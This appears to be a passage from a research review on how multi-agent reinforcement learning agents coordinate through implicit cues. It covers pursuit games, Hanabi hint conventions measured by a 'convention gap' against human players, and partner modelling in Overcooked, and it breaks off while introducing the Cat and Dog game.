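In a pursuit game, a teammate's position matters even if it reveals nothing about the teammate's plans, because it determines which escape routes are open. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, trained three pursuers to catch one evader. They played in a square whose opposite edges connect, so that an agent leaving on the right reappears on the left and nobody can be cornered. The evader did not learn. It always chose the heading $\theta_e$ that minimised

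$$U(\theta_e)=\sum_i \frac{1}{r_i}\cos(\theta_e-\tilde\theta_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the distance to pursuer $i$ and $\tilde\theta_i$ is the direction in which that pursuer lies. The cosine is largest when the evader heads straight for a pursuer, and nearby pursuers count for more. With pursuers at equal distances to the east, north and west, the evader runs south.

A faster pursuer can simply chase the evader, so the researchers made the pursuers slower than the evader. This also made the game hard to learn, since untrained pursuers almost never caught anything. The researchers started the pursuers at 1.2 times the evader's speed, which let them practise direct chases, and then slowed them in stages. Pursuers that trained at 0.7 times the evader's speed from the start never earned a reward for a capture.

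The fully trained team could still capture the evader at half its speed. Grupen and colleagues compared this team with three others:

| Pursuers | Could respond to teammates? | Result as they became slower |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, full view | Yes | Still succeeded at 0.5 of the evader's speed |
| Learned, teammates hidden | No | Failed at 0.8 and below |
| Programmed to encircle the evader | Yes | Failed at 0.8 and below |
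| Programmed to chase it directly | No | Success fell off at equal speed |

The pursuers that could not see their teammates settled into fixed roles, each catching the evader from the same relative angle every time. This worked while they were at least as fast as the evader, but they could not adjust when a teammate was out of place. The pursuers with a full view also had characteristic angles, but varied them between captures. They sometimes moved away from the evader, apparently to keep the formation intact.

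Instantaneous coordination, the mutual information between one agent's action and another's next action, measures how much the pursuers affected each other. It reached 0.375 bits per timestep for the full-view team and no more than 0.15 bits for any other team. The full-view team's score rose as the pursuers became slower and the task demanded more teamwork. At low speeds, nearly 30% of this team's timesteps showed above-average influence, compared with 10–15% for the other teams.

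However, the score also rose slightly at low speeds among the direct chasers, even though their program ignored teammates. Grupen and colleagues call this "phantom coordination". In one episode, three direct chasers moving at 0.4 times the evader's speed happened to form a triangle around it for 60 timesteps. The evader zigzagged, and all three kept turning towards it. Their actions were correlated because they were all responding to the evader.

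The same effect could account for part of the full-view team's 0.375 bits, since its tighter formations may have produced more of these shared reactions. The comparison with the team whose members could not see each other is better evidence, because both teams learned by the same method but only the full-view team could capture a much faster evader. That does not establish which cue the pursuers used, though. The researchers describe the influence as position-based, but their formal description of each agent's state includes both position and heading, and hiding a teammate removes both. In more recent work by Mi and colleagues, simulated prey needed their neighbours' relative positions but not their orientation to learn to herd, which suggests that position may be enough in games of this kind.

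Any competent team has to surround a faster evader, so a pursuer that moves to close the widest gap should be useful to unfamiliar teammates. Each pursuer's preferred angle of approach is more arbitrary. Two pursuers from different teams might both have learned to come from the left, and if neither adjusts, the right will stay open. Grupen and colleagues tested only teams that had trained together.

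### When movement becomes a signal

The pursuers received no reward for influencing each other. Jaques and colleagues did reward an agent for influence, in an earlier version of Clean Up, and its movement came to reveal apples outside a teammate's view. This agent stood still while waiting for apples to grow, whereas its teammates, which did not receive the extra reward, kept wandering. Its stillness also let an agent at the river infer that no apples had appeared. The researchers compare this to the waggle dance bees use to indicate food.

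Agents have to go for apples to do the task, but they don't have to stand still between them. This agent's teammates wandered instead, and a newcomer who wandered as they did would reveal little by moving. The meaning of this agent's movement therefore depended on a habit that another training run might not have produced. Seeing such habits was also not enough for agents to make the best use of them. Jaques and colleagues trained a comparison group whose members could always see each other's actions but got no reward for influence. It did better than ordinary agents but eventually collected less than the groups with the extra reward.

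A reward for influence has a weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, in that an agent could also earn it by getting in someone's way. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, rewarded a narrower effect. Their agents hold private information, such as a card, and each has a belief module that estimates the partner's information from the partner's past actions. An agent earns a bonus when its action makes the partner's belief more accurate:

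$$r_c = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(x\,\|\,b^{*})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(x\,\|\,b_{t+1})$$

Here $x$ is the agent's true private information, $b^*$ is the partner's most accurate belief about it so far, and $b_{t+1}$ is the partner's belief after seeing the action. When $x$ is a single card, each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the partner gives to that card. If an action raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the bonus is $\ln 0.9-\ln 0.5\approx 0.59$. If the action changes what the partner does without making its belief about $x$ more accurate, there is no bonus.

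Training alternates between the agent's belief module and its policy. The belief module learns from games played with the current policy, and the policy then learns to act informatively given the new beliefs. In a small test game, two players each received one of two cards, and the second player saw the first player's action but not the first player's card. The agents came close to the best possible score. Tian and colleagues also applied the method to bridge bidding without opponents.

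The bonus does not favour any particular code. In the card game, the first player could use either of two actions to indicate a given card, as long as the partner's belief module decoded it the same way. In the main version of the method, the partners share one belief module and one policy, so they always agree on the code. Tian and colleagues note that success depends on how similar the partners' belief models are, and leave the effect of differences to future work.

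Later research has made such codes more explicit. In *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (2024), Wang, Chen and colleagues set aside a group of actions whose main effect is to provide information, such as hints in Hanabi, and gave all agents the same map from messages to those actions. Agents decode a message by looking up their partner's action in the map, without having to infer why the partner chose it. In Hanabi, the method averaged 24.91 of 25 points, compared with 23.81 for the best earlier learning algorithm the researchers cite. One version of the method assigns messages to actions at random before training, so a partner without the map could not work out the code from the rules of the game.

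## Which cues do agents use when one partner gives hints to another?

Most Hanabi agents learn during training what a partner's hint implies beyond its literal content, rather than using a fixed map from hints to messages. Nobody writes down these learned meanings, but researchers can look for them by comparing how often an agent's plays fail with the failure rate predicted from literal information alone.

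### The convention gap

For $N$ plays, Fukushima and colleagues define the convention gap as

$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the literal probability that play $i$ fails, and $y_i$ is 1 if it did fail and 0 if it succeeded. Fukushima and Puphal give an example with five plays whose literal probabilities of failure are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, which average 40%. If one of the five plays fails, the actual rate is 20%, so the gap is 20 percentage points.

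The hints for the partly identified card described earlier show that it is red or blue with a rank from 2 to 5, which fits 14 cards in the deck. A blue 2 and a blue 3 are already in the blue stack, which has reached 3. The player can also see a red 2, a red 3, a red 4 and the other blue 3 in the partner's hand or the discard pile. That leaves eight cards: two blue 4s and one each of the red 2, red 3, red 4, red 5, blue 2 and blue 5. All but the red 2 and the two blue 4s would fail, so the chance of failing is 5/8.

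Hints about the other cards in the hand can change the answer. If the player also held a card known to be a blue 4, only seven possibilities would remain for the first card, and five of them would fail. Fukushima and colleagues therefore calculate the probabilities for the whole hand together.

The gap provably approaches zero over many games under three conditions. The shuffle must be fair, the player must act only on what has happened in the game, and the partner's choice of hints must reveal nothing beyond their literal content. Every arrangement of the hidden cards that fits the record is then equally likely, as the calculation assumes. A partner meets the last condition if it picks one of the player's cards at random and names that card's colour or rank. In simulations that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 percentage points over about two million plays.

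A positive gap suggests that the partner's choices were informative, but it does not prove that a convention exists. A partner who prefers to hint playable cards can also produce a positive gap. When a simulated player played whatever card such a partner had just hinted, the gap was 15.5 percentage points. The gap also does not distinguish a player who interprets hints as instructions from one who follows a fixed habit that the partner has learned to exploit. Fukushima and colleagues suggest swapping partners to tell such explanations apart.

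A partner's choices can be informative even when the gap is near zero. An agent that plays only cards it knows to be safe has a gap of zero, whatever its partner does. Fukushima and colleagues simulated pairs of rule-based agents and found a gap of −0.6 percentage points, but 82% of those agents' plays carried no literal risk. Positive and negative gaps in different situations can also cancel out.

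### A colour hint as an instruction to play

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced off-belief learning (OBL), which produces a series of agents that interpret hints more and more freely. The first-level agent learns to read past actions only for their literal content, and each later agent reads them as if the agent one level below had taken them. Fukushima and colleagues measured the gap for five levels, with each agent playing 1,000 games with a copy of itself.

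| OBL level | Literal risk of the cards played | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |

The higher levels play cards that look riskier on literal information, but fewer of their plays fail. Level 1 plays more cautiously, and Hu and colleagues found that it knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards it played. Although it reads hints literally, it does slightly better than a calculation from literal information predicts, probably because its partner, a copy of itself, gives useful hints.

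To find out where the gap comes from, Fukushima and Puphal sorted the plays by what had happened to the card beforehand. In one situation, the player plays a card immediately after the partner hints its colour. A literal reader learns nothing about the card's rank from such a hint, so 41.1% of these plays should fail at level 5, but only 0.8% do. These plays make up 40.4% of all plays at level 5, so their gap of 40.3 percentage points contributes $0.404\times40.3\approx16.3$ points of the total 21.7, or 75.1%. At level 1, the gap for the same situation was only 1.0 point. To a first approximation, agents at the higher levels have learned that a colour hint means "play this card".

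This rule is partly grounded in the task. When Fukushima and Puphal paired a level-5 agent with a level-1 partner, the level-5 agent still played many cards straight after colour hints, but 13.3% of these plays failed, compared with about 1% when it played with a copy of itself. The gap in this situation fell to 14.1 percentage points but did not disappear, apparently because level 1 also tends to hint playable cards. This suggests that perhaps a third of the colour cue's benefit remains with a partner that does not share the rule, though the comparison is rough because a different partner also leads to different plays. OBL agents do not learn to revise their trust in a partner's hints, whereas *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) describes a Hanabi policy that trusts them less after one failed play and stops giving them extra weight after two.

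The choice of colour over rank seems more arbitrary. Hu and colleagues trained agents with Other-Play, a different method for zero-shot coordination, and most of the agents marked playable cards by rank. If the red stack had reached 2 and the partner had just drawn the red 3, these agents would hint "3", and the partner would play it. The researchers had to give extra reward for colour hints during the first half of training to produce colour-based agents reliably. The level-4 OBL agent averaged 21.8 points with a colour-based partner and 14.5 with a rank-based one.

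Other codes depend even less on the hinted card. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes trained agents that used a rank hint to tell the partner to play the fifth card in its hand. A newcomer might guess that a hinted card is playable, but would have no reason to connect a rank with the fifth position.

### Old hints and missing warnings

The colour rule does not require a recent hint. Fukushima and Puphal also sorted the plays into about a hundred finer categories, using half the games to define the categories and the other half to measure them. At level 5, the gap was highest, at 62.2 percentage points, for cards that had received only a colour hint and that the player had kept for at least one turn before playing. Immediate plays after a colour hint had a gap of about 57 points in the largest category. The broader classification hid this because it grouped the delayed plays with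 all other cards hinted earlier, and the gap for the whole group was only 6.4 points.

At levels 2 and 3, the best single predictor of a play's gap was whether the card was the newest in the hand, but at levels 4 and 5 it was whether the card had received only colour hints. Results from separate training runs were very similar for the largest categories at each level and differed mainly in rare ones.

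The gap also varies during the game. At level 5, it is about 7 percentage points in the first five turns, rises to 37 around turn 20, and falls to between 4 and 6 at the end. The actual failure rate stays between 1.9% and 3.2% throughout. The agents therefore take their greatest literal risks in the middle of the game without failing noticeably more often.

Agents occasionally play cards they have received no hint about. When a level 1 agent plays its newest card without a hint, it fails 13.9 percentage points more often than the literal calculation predicts. This makes sense if its partner tends to hint playable cards, since the cards left without a hint are then less likely to be playable. A level 5 agent making the same kind of play fails 23.5 percentage points less often than predicted.

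Fukushima and Puphal suggest that level 5 may treat the absence of a warning as a sign that the newest card is safe, since the partner might have acted if it were dangerous to play. The evidence at level 5 is thin because fewer than 1% of its plays are of this kind, and the researchers did not test the explanation by changing what the partner did. The agent might instead have learned to play the newest card in certain circumstances without inferring anything from the partner's silence.

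### What happens when a cue is blocked

A large gap shows where agents do better than literal information allows, but not how much they would lose without the cue. To measure that loss, Fukushima and Puphal removed the network's top-ranked action whenever it was to play a card in a chosen category, and used the next-ranked action instead. They ran each test on the same 1,000 shuffled decks so they could compare scores deck by deck.

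To control for general disruption, the researchers also ran random masks, which blocked the agents' preferred plays as often as some of the targeted masks did, but without regard to category. They used the results to estimate how many points a team loses from disruption alone at a given blocking frequency. Any further loss under a targeted mask is the excess loss. As a check, they blocked three categories with little or no gap, and the excess loss never exceeded about a tenth of a point.

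In one test, both players at level 5 were prevented from playing a card immediately after their partner hinted its colour. The average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. But the agents still used the information in the colour hints, making many of the blocked plays later. The share of plays on cards hinted earlier rose from 34% to 66%, and the gap for these plays grew from 6.4 to 17.5 percentage points, while their failure rate did not change.

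The score fell much further, by 5.77 points, when the researchers forbade the agents to play any card that had received only colour hints, however long they waited. The overall gap fell to 3.5 percentage points. The agents discarded more and mostly played cards they had fully identified, which usually takes more hints. Some of the loss in each of these two tests must come from general disruption, because the random masks blocked plays far less often.

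Among the finer categories, the one that contributed most to the gap made up 12.6% of plays and had a gap of about 57 percentage points. Blocking it lowered the score by 0.39 points, but blocking random plays equally often lowered it by 0.27. Only 0.12 points could be due to the cue itself, and the uncertainty around that figure includes zero. None of the eight categories that contributed most to the gap clearly lowered the score more than random blocking did when blocked alone. Blocking one of them seemed to help slightly, but a further test on new decks was inconclusive.

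The agents lost 1.84 points when all eight categories were blocked together, but the losses from blocking them one at a time add up to only 0.77. This is probably because the agents can often use the same information in another way. If blocking one category stops them from playing a card straight after a colour hint, they can still play it two turns later. The overall gap shows the same substitution. The eight categories had contributed 17.3 percentage points to it, but blocking them reduced it by only 7, from 21.3 to 14.3, and one category of delayed plays after colour hints grew from 1.5% of plays to 16.3%.

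The cue that stands out most in an agent's behaviour may be easy to replace. The gap between using a cue and relying on literal information alone depends on how often agents use the cue and how much it improves on that information. The harm from losing the cue depends on what else the agents could do. Losing a rarely used cue could do more harm if it were the only way to learn something important.

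These performance losses apply to fixed policies. Fukushima and Puphal did not retrain the agents under the new restrictions, and the masks put them in situations that were uncommon in training. Retrained agents might lose less, perhaps by switching to rank hints. Most of the tests also used a single level-5 model. The results come from a single game, so it is unclear how readily agents in other games would find substitutes.

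### How expert human pairs compare

The human games come from Hanab Live, a website whose regular players include H-Group, a community founded in 2016. H-Group's members agree on conventions before they play, and its published guides teach these to newcomers. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 9,017 plays by 155 players from the site. The literal calculation predicted that 31.4% of these plays would fail, but only 5.3% did.

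These players seem to have used information beyond the literal meaning of the hints when choosing a card. If they had always played the card that was safest given the literal meaning alone, 15.6% of their plays would have failed, about three times as many as actually did. The timing of hints also helped to predict which card they chose.

The human gap is larger than that of any OBL level, but the people scored lower than level 5, averaging 18.5 points against about 24. A second, non-overlapping collection of 1,858 games from the same website had a gap of 27.6 percentage points and a very similar pattern across situations.

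| What had happened to the card before the play | Level 5: share of plays (gap) | Human pairs: share of plays (gap) |
|---|---|---|
| Partner has just hinted its colour | 40.4% (+40.3) | 29.0% (+40.9) |
| Partner has just hinted its rank | 24.3% (+11.9) | 24.5% (+20.1) |
| A partner's hint touched it earlier | 33.7% (+6.4) | 41.1% (+16.8) |
| No hint has touched it; newest card | 0.8% (+23.5) | 2.9% (+48.8) |
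| No hint has touched it; older card | 0.7% (+18.3) | 2.5% (+43.2) |

People and level-5 agents get almost the same benefit from a fresh colour hint. When Fukushima and Puphal compared finer categories, leaving out those where people exceeded every OBL level, the human pattern was not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2. The clearest difference was in what they call indirect reference, which covers hints meant to get the partner to play a card other than the one the hint touches.

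H-Group's best-known version is the finesse. In an example from the players' guide *level 2*, the blue stack has reached 1, and Alice hints "3" to Bob. Bob already knew that one of his cards was blue, and he now knows it is the blue 3. He can't play it until someone plays the blue 2. By convention, the hint means that the blue 2 is available. Bob has no other card known to be blue, so he plays his leftmost unhinted card, expecting it to be the blue 2. All Bob knows about this card from the hint's literal meaning is that it is not a 3.

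When people played a card after a colour hint that touched a different card, the gap was 61.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for level 5. After rank hints, the gaps were 41.1 and 10.3. People also made such plays far more often, with those after colour hints making up 2.64% of human plays and 0.28% of level 5's. The contrast is sharpest when no hint has touched the card played. People made 193 such plays after a colour hint to another card. Based on literal information alone, 69.6% of them should have failed, but only 5.7% did.

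Indirect reference also explains much of the human advantage with cards that have received no hint. Of the 484 human plays of such cards, 286 came immediately after a hint to another card. The rest mostly followed a partner's play or discard. For these plays, the gap was 29.4 percentage points for humans and 24.0 for level-5 agents, a difference well within the uncertainty. If these plays depend on a missing warning, people and level-5 agents may be about equally good at interpreting it.

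### What a finesse requires

Bob can work out part of a finesse without a convention. If Alice is competent and gives a hint about a card that cannot yet be played, she may have a reason, and the card that must be played first could be in Bob's hand. But he needs a convention to know which of his cards to play. Players have agreed on the leftmost card without a hint, which is an arbitrary choice because they could have agreed on the rightmost instead.

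*Intro to Referential Sieve* describes another system taught to Hanab Live players, in which a colour hint normally means that the partner should play the card immediately to the left of the one it touches. A rank hint usually means that a neighbouring card is safe to discard. If some pairs in the data used this system, it could explain some of the indirect reference after colour hints, but it would not readily explain the large human gap after rank hints. This is clearly a convention, because the same colour hint can mean that a player should play the card it touches or that card's neighbour, depending on the system.

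A finesse also depends on what the partners know about each other. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) use logic to analyse such a situation in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*. Bob can learn something new from Alice's hint if he knows her strategy. But Alice can safely give the hint only if she knows that he knows her strategy, because otherwise she could not rely on him to play the missing card.

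With three players, the response to a finesse is itself a cue. In an example from H-Group's *The Finesse*, Alice hints "red" to Cathy, who holds the red 4, while Bob holds the missing red 3 with no hint on it. Bob plays it at once. Cathy cannot see her own card, but she infers from the timing of Bob's play that it is the red 4. If Bob discarded instead, Cathy would think she had the red 3 and might misplay the 4. H-Group therefore teaches players to respond to a finesse immediately, even when they have other important cards to play.

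OBL may lack the finesse because an agent at one level interprets hints as if they came from an agent one level below. If the lower-level agent never hints one card to request another, the higher-level agent has no reason to respond to such a hint, and so gains nothing by giving one. Fukushima and Puphal also suggest that OBL cannot represent such hints. Adding levels may not help, since the gap for indirect reference stayed low at all five levels.

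Human players learn the finesse from each other. Pairs with only one game together in the data, whose members each appeared in at most two games, had a gap of 22.1 percentage points, compared with 26.6 for pairs with at least five games together. Some pairs in the first group may have played together outside the data, but the small difference suggests that most players knew the conventions before they were paired. The figures therefore describe people who had learned a common system and may not generalize to casual players.

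### Copying human play

Imitating these games does not necessarily reproduce their conventions. Fukushima and Puphal trained a network to copy human moves from 1,700 games and paired it with a level-5 agent. In the largest category of fresh colour-hint plays, the network's gap was 59.9 percentage points, slightly higher than the level-5 agent's. But its gap for indirect reference after colour hints was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for the people on Hanab Live. The network sometimes played its newest card without a hint, as people do, but apparently at the wrong moments, and 95.5% of those plays failed.

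A network trained in the same way on the same number of level-5 games largely kept the pattern of its source, so the training method alone does not explain the loss. The human plays in question are rare, so the imitator may have had too few examples to learn when to make them. Networks trained on more level-5 games copied their source more closely, and more human games might have the same effect. Researchers often use imitators in place of human partners, and some have trained them on far larger collections of games. Fukushima and Puphal did not test whether those imitators preserve the finesse.

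## Do agents model their partner, or settle into fixed habits?

Two cooks can work well together without paying attention to each other. If they have trained together until one always fetches onions and the other always serves, each can follow its routine. An agent could instead track what its current partner is like and adjust to it. Both approaches can earn the same score with a familiar partner.

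Researchers have found evidence of both. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple cooking agents learned to represent their partners' abilities, although nothing in their design was meant for that purpose. Another group argued in the same year that agents trained together often rely on conventions instead of observation and memory. The group's larger follow-up, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026), found that memory reliably raised scores in only 16 of 37 common test scenarios.

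### Partners who work at different speeds

Mon-Williams and colleagues trained their Overcooked agent with a recurrent network, whose hidden state can serve as a memory across timesteps. The agent's partner could either put ingredients in the pot or fetch a dish, fill it with soup and deliver it. A separate network handled each job, and the researchers varied how often each network could act. One partner might act every four timesteps when handling ingredients but every two when serving.

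The agent had an extra action that set its partner's job. To use it well, the agent needed to know which job the partner did faster. It had to infer this from what happened over time, because a fast cook and a slow cook can look the same in a single view of the kitchen.

The researchers then tested the agent with partners whose speeds it had not encountered in training. It made more soup than a memoryless network and more than a recurrent network trained with only one partner. Its partners also divided their time between jobs in a way that better matched their strengths.

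Mon-Williams and colleagues looked for a representation of the partner in agents' hidden states, which they recorded during play with 46 partners in five small kitchens. They trained linear probes to decode each partner's speed at each job. At the start of an episode, before the agent had seen its partner act, the probes did no better than a baseline trained on random data. Their accuracy rose during the episode and was highest for the agent that had trained with varied partners and could assign their jobs.

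Variety among partners was not enough to produce this result. Another agent trained with varied partners but could not control which job they did, and its hidden states revealed even less about their speeds than those of the agent trained with a single partner. The agent's own pace also mattered. It settled on a policy that did not depend on the partner's abilities when the researchers let it act faster, and it struggled to learn the task when they slowed it down.

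In a further test, the partner began an episode fast at one job and slow at the other, and after 300 timesteps these speeds were swapped. Soup production recovered after the switch in all three kitchens tested. The agent moved its partner from the first job to the second, and the agent's hidden states came to resemble those from episodes where the partner was fast at the second job throughout. The agent had been trained with such switches at varying times, so it had learned to allow for changes in a partner's abilities.

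The researchers also trained agents that could not see their partner and observed only their own position, the direction they faced and what they were holding. Their partner supplied the ingredients, and the researchers varied its competence by making some of its actions random. With six new partners, recurrent agents trained with varied partners averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent agent trained with one partner. A memoryless network averaged 1.08, but it would probably struggle with any partner because it observed so little.

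These agents cannot have used the partner's position or facing direction. Presumably they relied on the effects of the partner's work, such as whether the pot held soup when they tried to fill a dish. Such a cue is task-driven, because a cook who supplies ingredients reliably will fill the pot sooner in any kitchen.

### Routines that need no partner model

The 2025 argument for fixed habits centres on a small Prediction Game, in which agents repeatedly choose from a few actions and score by predicting another agent's action. Agents that had trained together scored 9.97, while recurrent agents that could see nothing still scored 8.94, about 90% as much. Agents that learned together had settled into fixed patterns of action, so they could predict each other without seeing anything.

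The blind agents' score shows that a routine is nearly enough in this game, but not whether the agents that could see were also following one. To find out, the researchers replaced two of the partners with programmed agents that did not adapt, and scores fell to between 4.57 and 4.80. Some loss was probably unavoidable, since programmed agents do nothing to fit in with the others. But their behaviour was regular, so an agent that had learned to follow its partners' actions in general should have coped better.

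The researchers then changed the training so that a routine would no longer work. They paired the learners with programmed agents that repeated each action for a set number of steps before moving on to the next. With four actions and three repeats, an episode might begin 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3. The starting action varied at random between episodes, so a blind agent could not infer where the cycle had begun. A memoryless agent that saw only the last action could not distinguish the first repeat from the third. Its best strategy was to predict the same action again, which is right two times in three. An agent that saw the first action and counted the steps could predict all the rest.

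Under these conditions, recurrent agents learned to use what they saw. The earlier agents that settled into routines were the same kind of network, so they could have learned this too, but joint training had not required it.

The group also looked at standard test environments. In MABrax, where several agents control different joints of one simulated robot, memoryless networks did better than recurrent ones. In some tasks, agents that received no observations still achieved non-trivial scores. In SMAX, a combat game modelled on *StarCraft*, the researchers used maps with random starting positions and information that only some teammates could see. Recurrent agents did much better than memoryless ones on these maps.

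In Hanabi, the mutual information between agents' observations and actions was 69% of the maximum possible, compared with about 22% in SMAX, so the Hanabi agents were clearly responding to what they observed. Yet memory did not significantly improve their scores in the 2026 tests. One reason may be that the agents could see every discarded card and did not need to remember them.

Hanabi therefore suggests that an agent can do something between ignoring its partner and modelling it. The agent can respond to every hint, but in the same way whoever gives it. The colour-hint rule that off-belief learning produces seems to work like this, since it depends on the partner's latest action but not on any estimate of what this particular partner is like.

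For the wider set of 37 scenarios, Tessera and colleagues measured how much an agent's memory reveals about its action beyond what its current observation already reveals:

$$I(H;A\mid O)$$

Here $H$ is the agent's memory, $A$ its action and $O$ its current observation. The researchers compared the result with a baseline made by shuffling the actions within each episode. Memory and action were linked in all 37 scenarios, but agents with memory scored reliably higher in only 16. Memory did not reliably improve scores in any of the five original Overcooked kitchens, or in 11 newer ones that hide some information from each cook. In all five original kitchens, the cooks' simultaneous actions were linked more closely than their observations could explain, but one cook's past behaviour helped predict the other's next action in only two. The researchers interpret this as a sign of rigid conventions,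 though they note that their measures show statistical dependence, not cause.

### When a partner is worth modelling

Memory therefore helped in Overcooked in one study and not in the other, most likely because the partners differed. Tessera and colleagues trained each cook with the same teammates throughout. Mon-Williams and colleagues kept changing the partner's speeds, which an agent cannot tell from a single view of the kitchen.

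A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Let $V(a,\theta)$ be the expected reward when the agent follows plan $a$ with a partner of type $\theta$. The most an agent can gain by knowing its partner's type is

$$G=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max_a V(a,\theta)\big]-\max_a\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[V(a,\theta)\big]$$

The first term is the reward from choosing the best plan for each partner, and the second is the reward from the best single plan for all of them. Suppose half the partners are faster with ingredients and half at serving, and a team makes 10 soups if the partner gets its better job and 6 otherwise. The team averages 8 soups if the agent always assigns the same job and 10 if the agent knows which job its partner does better, so $G$ is 2.

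If the agent trains with only one type of partner, $G$ is zero, because the best plan never changes. $G$ is also zero if the agent is quick enough to make 12 soups with either partner by doing most of the work itself. If the agent cannot assign the jobs, it gains only what it can by changing its own behaviour. In this invented kitchen, modelling the partner helps under the same conditions in which Mon-Williams and colleagues found the clearest representations. The formula also fits their blind agents, which could not give orders but could take on more of the work when the partner was unreliable.

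The Prediction Game follows the same pattern. Teammates who train together change as they learn, but probably slowly enough for training to adjust the agent's routine, so the agent does not have to recognise anything new during an episode. When the starting action varies between episodes, no single routine can fit them all.

The task can have a similar effect even when the training method and the variety of teammates stay the same. Tessera and colleagues trained agents in three simple movement games. The agents' memory affected their actions least in a game where each agent could see its partner's goal and receive detailed messages at every step, and most in a game where agents had to spread out over several landmarks without exchanging messages.

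Variety among partners also mattered in a game where the players' interests conflict. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. In each round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The agents played half their training episodes against other learners and half against simple programmed players with randomly chosen strategies, without being told which kind they faced.

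Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate with each other. In a separate test, an agent trained only against the programmed players worked out within an episode what kind of opponent it had and adjusted its play. When Weis and colleagues removed the programmed players, or told the agents who their opponent was, the agents ended up defecting. The researchers conclude that agents learn to infer an opponent's strategy only if they need to. But in these two cases they compared how much the agents cooperated, which is indirect evidence of whether an agent is inferring anything.

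Agents may not learn to model others even when they could gain a lot by doing so. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), novices shared an environment with experts and could have done much better by following them. Reward was rare, and novices trained on reward alone failed to benefit from the experts' behaviour, while those with an additional objective, such as predicting their next observation, succeeded. Learning was easier for the cooks in Mon-Williams and colleagues' study because, early in training, they also earned reward for intermediate steps such as putting onions in the pot.

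### Is the decoded information used?

The agents that Mon-Williams and colleagues trained clearly behaved differently with different partners, but the probes do not show that the partner speeds decoded from the agents' hidden states caused this. A probe could partly decode speed even from the hidden states of the agent trained with a single partner, which had never had a reason to tell partners apart. This may be because a recurrent network keeps traces of recent events, and there is more finished soup in the kitchen when the partner is fast.

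The agent may also retain some record of its own choices, such as having given its partner the serving job for 200 timesteps. If it tends to give that job to fast servers, a probe could decode the partner's speed from that record. The researchers also tested the probes on new episodes with the same 46 partners, so the results do not show how well the probes would work for other speeds. For each kitchen, they analysed the best of five training runs, so the results also do not show how often such representations emerge.

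The study concerns ability more than intention, because the agent assigned the partner's job and did not have to guess what the partner was about to do. Neither study isolates the cues. A partner's speed could be visible in how long it stands still, how soon it returns to the pot or how quickly onions accumulate, but the researchers did not vary these separately. The Prediction Game has only one visible cue, the other agents' actions, and the replacement test shows that the agents did not use it flexibly.

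*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* gives better evidence that agents act on what they know about a partner. It compares an agent's choices in identical kitchen states. The agent had trained with partners taken from early, middle and late stages of their own training, and had also learned to predict the next state of the game. A probe could decode the partner's stage from the agent's memory, with increasing accuracy during an episode. The same analysis failed on an agent trained in self-play, but that agent also lacked the prediction objective, so either difference could explain the failure.

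In one example, this agent holds an onion in Coordination Ring. The nearest pot needs two more onions, and the other pot needs one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the nearest pot, apparently because it expects the partner to add the last onion. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to put its onion in the other pot, which completes that soup. Across all five standard kitchens, the agents' actions in a given state depended on the partner's training stage more than chance would explain.

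The agent sees the same thing at that moment in each case, so the difference must come from its memory. But the memory could contain something simpler than an estimate of skill, such as how many soups the team has delivered. The paper acknowledges that the memory captures broad skill and not what a particular partner intends to do next.

To find out whether an agent uses its estimate of a partner's intent, researchers have to change that estimate. The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes a small test of this, in which an agent's partner headed for one of three corridors. A probe's score for decoding the partner's choice rose from 0.34, about chance, at the start to 0.90 by the fifth step. The author then added the probe's direction to the agent's memory during play, which slightly shifted the agent's immediate action probabilities but did not change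 its longer-term behaviour.

The agent may not have used the decoded information, or it may have corrected the false estimate as soon as it saw the partner again. The technique has worked on a single agent in a box-pushing puzzle, where researchers used it to make the agent take needlessly long routes.

Overcooked would allow a more direct test. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest starting an episode with a hidden state saved from an earlier one, to see whether the agent adapts faster to the same partner. A researcher could also start the agent with a hidden state from play with a slow server, then pair it with a fast one. If the agent relies on the hidden state, it should first assign the wrong job, then correct itself as it observes the new partner.

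## Does reliance on such cues make coordination fail with new partners?

An agent that responds to every partner in the same way will cope with a stranger only if the stranger's behaviour predicts the same things as its earlier partners' behaviour did. There is strong evidence that conventions often stop working when agents from separate training runs meet. Researchers have hardly tested whether task-driven cues, such as the direction a cook faces, stop working too. An agent does not always do worse without a cue it has been using.

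### How self-play gives an action a meaning

Hu and colleagues tested off-belief learning on a small game now called Cat and Dog. Alice sees a pet, which is randomly a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which it is. Alice can turn on a light bulb or leave it off, and neither choice changes the score. She can also remove a wall so that Bob sees the pet, which loses the pair 5 points, or end the game, which earns them 1. If the game continues, Bob earns 10 points for a correct guess, loses 10 for a wrong one, or earns 0.5 for declining to guess. If Alice removes the wall and Bob guesses correctly, the pair earns 10 − 5 = 5 points.

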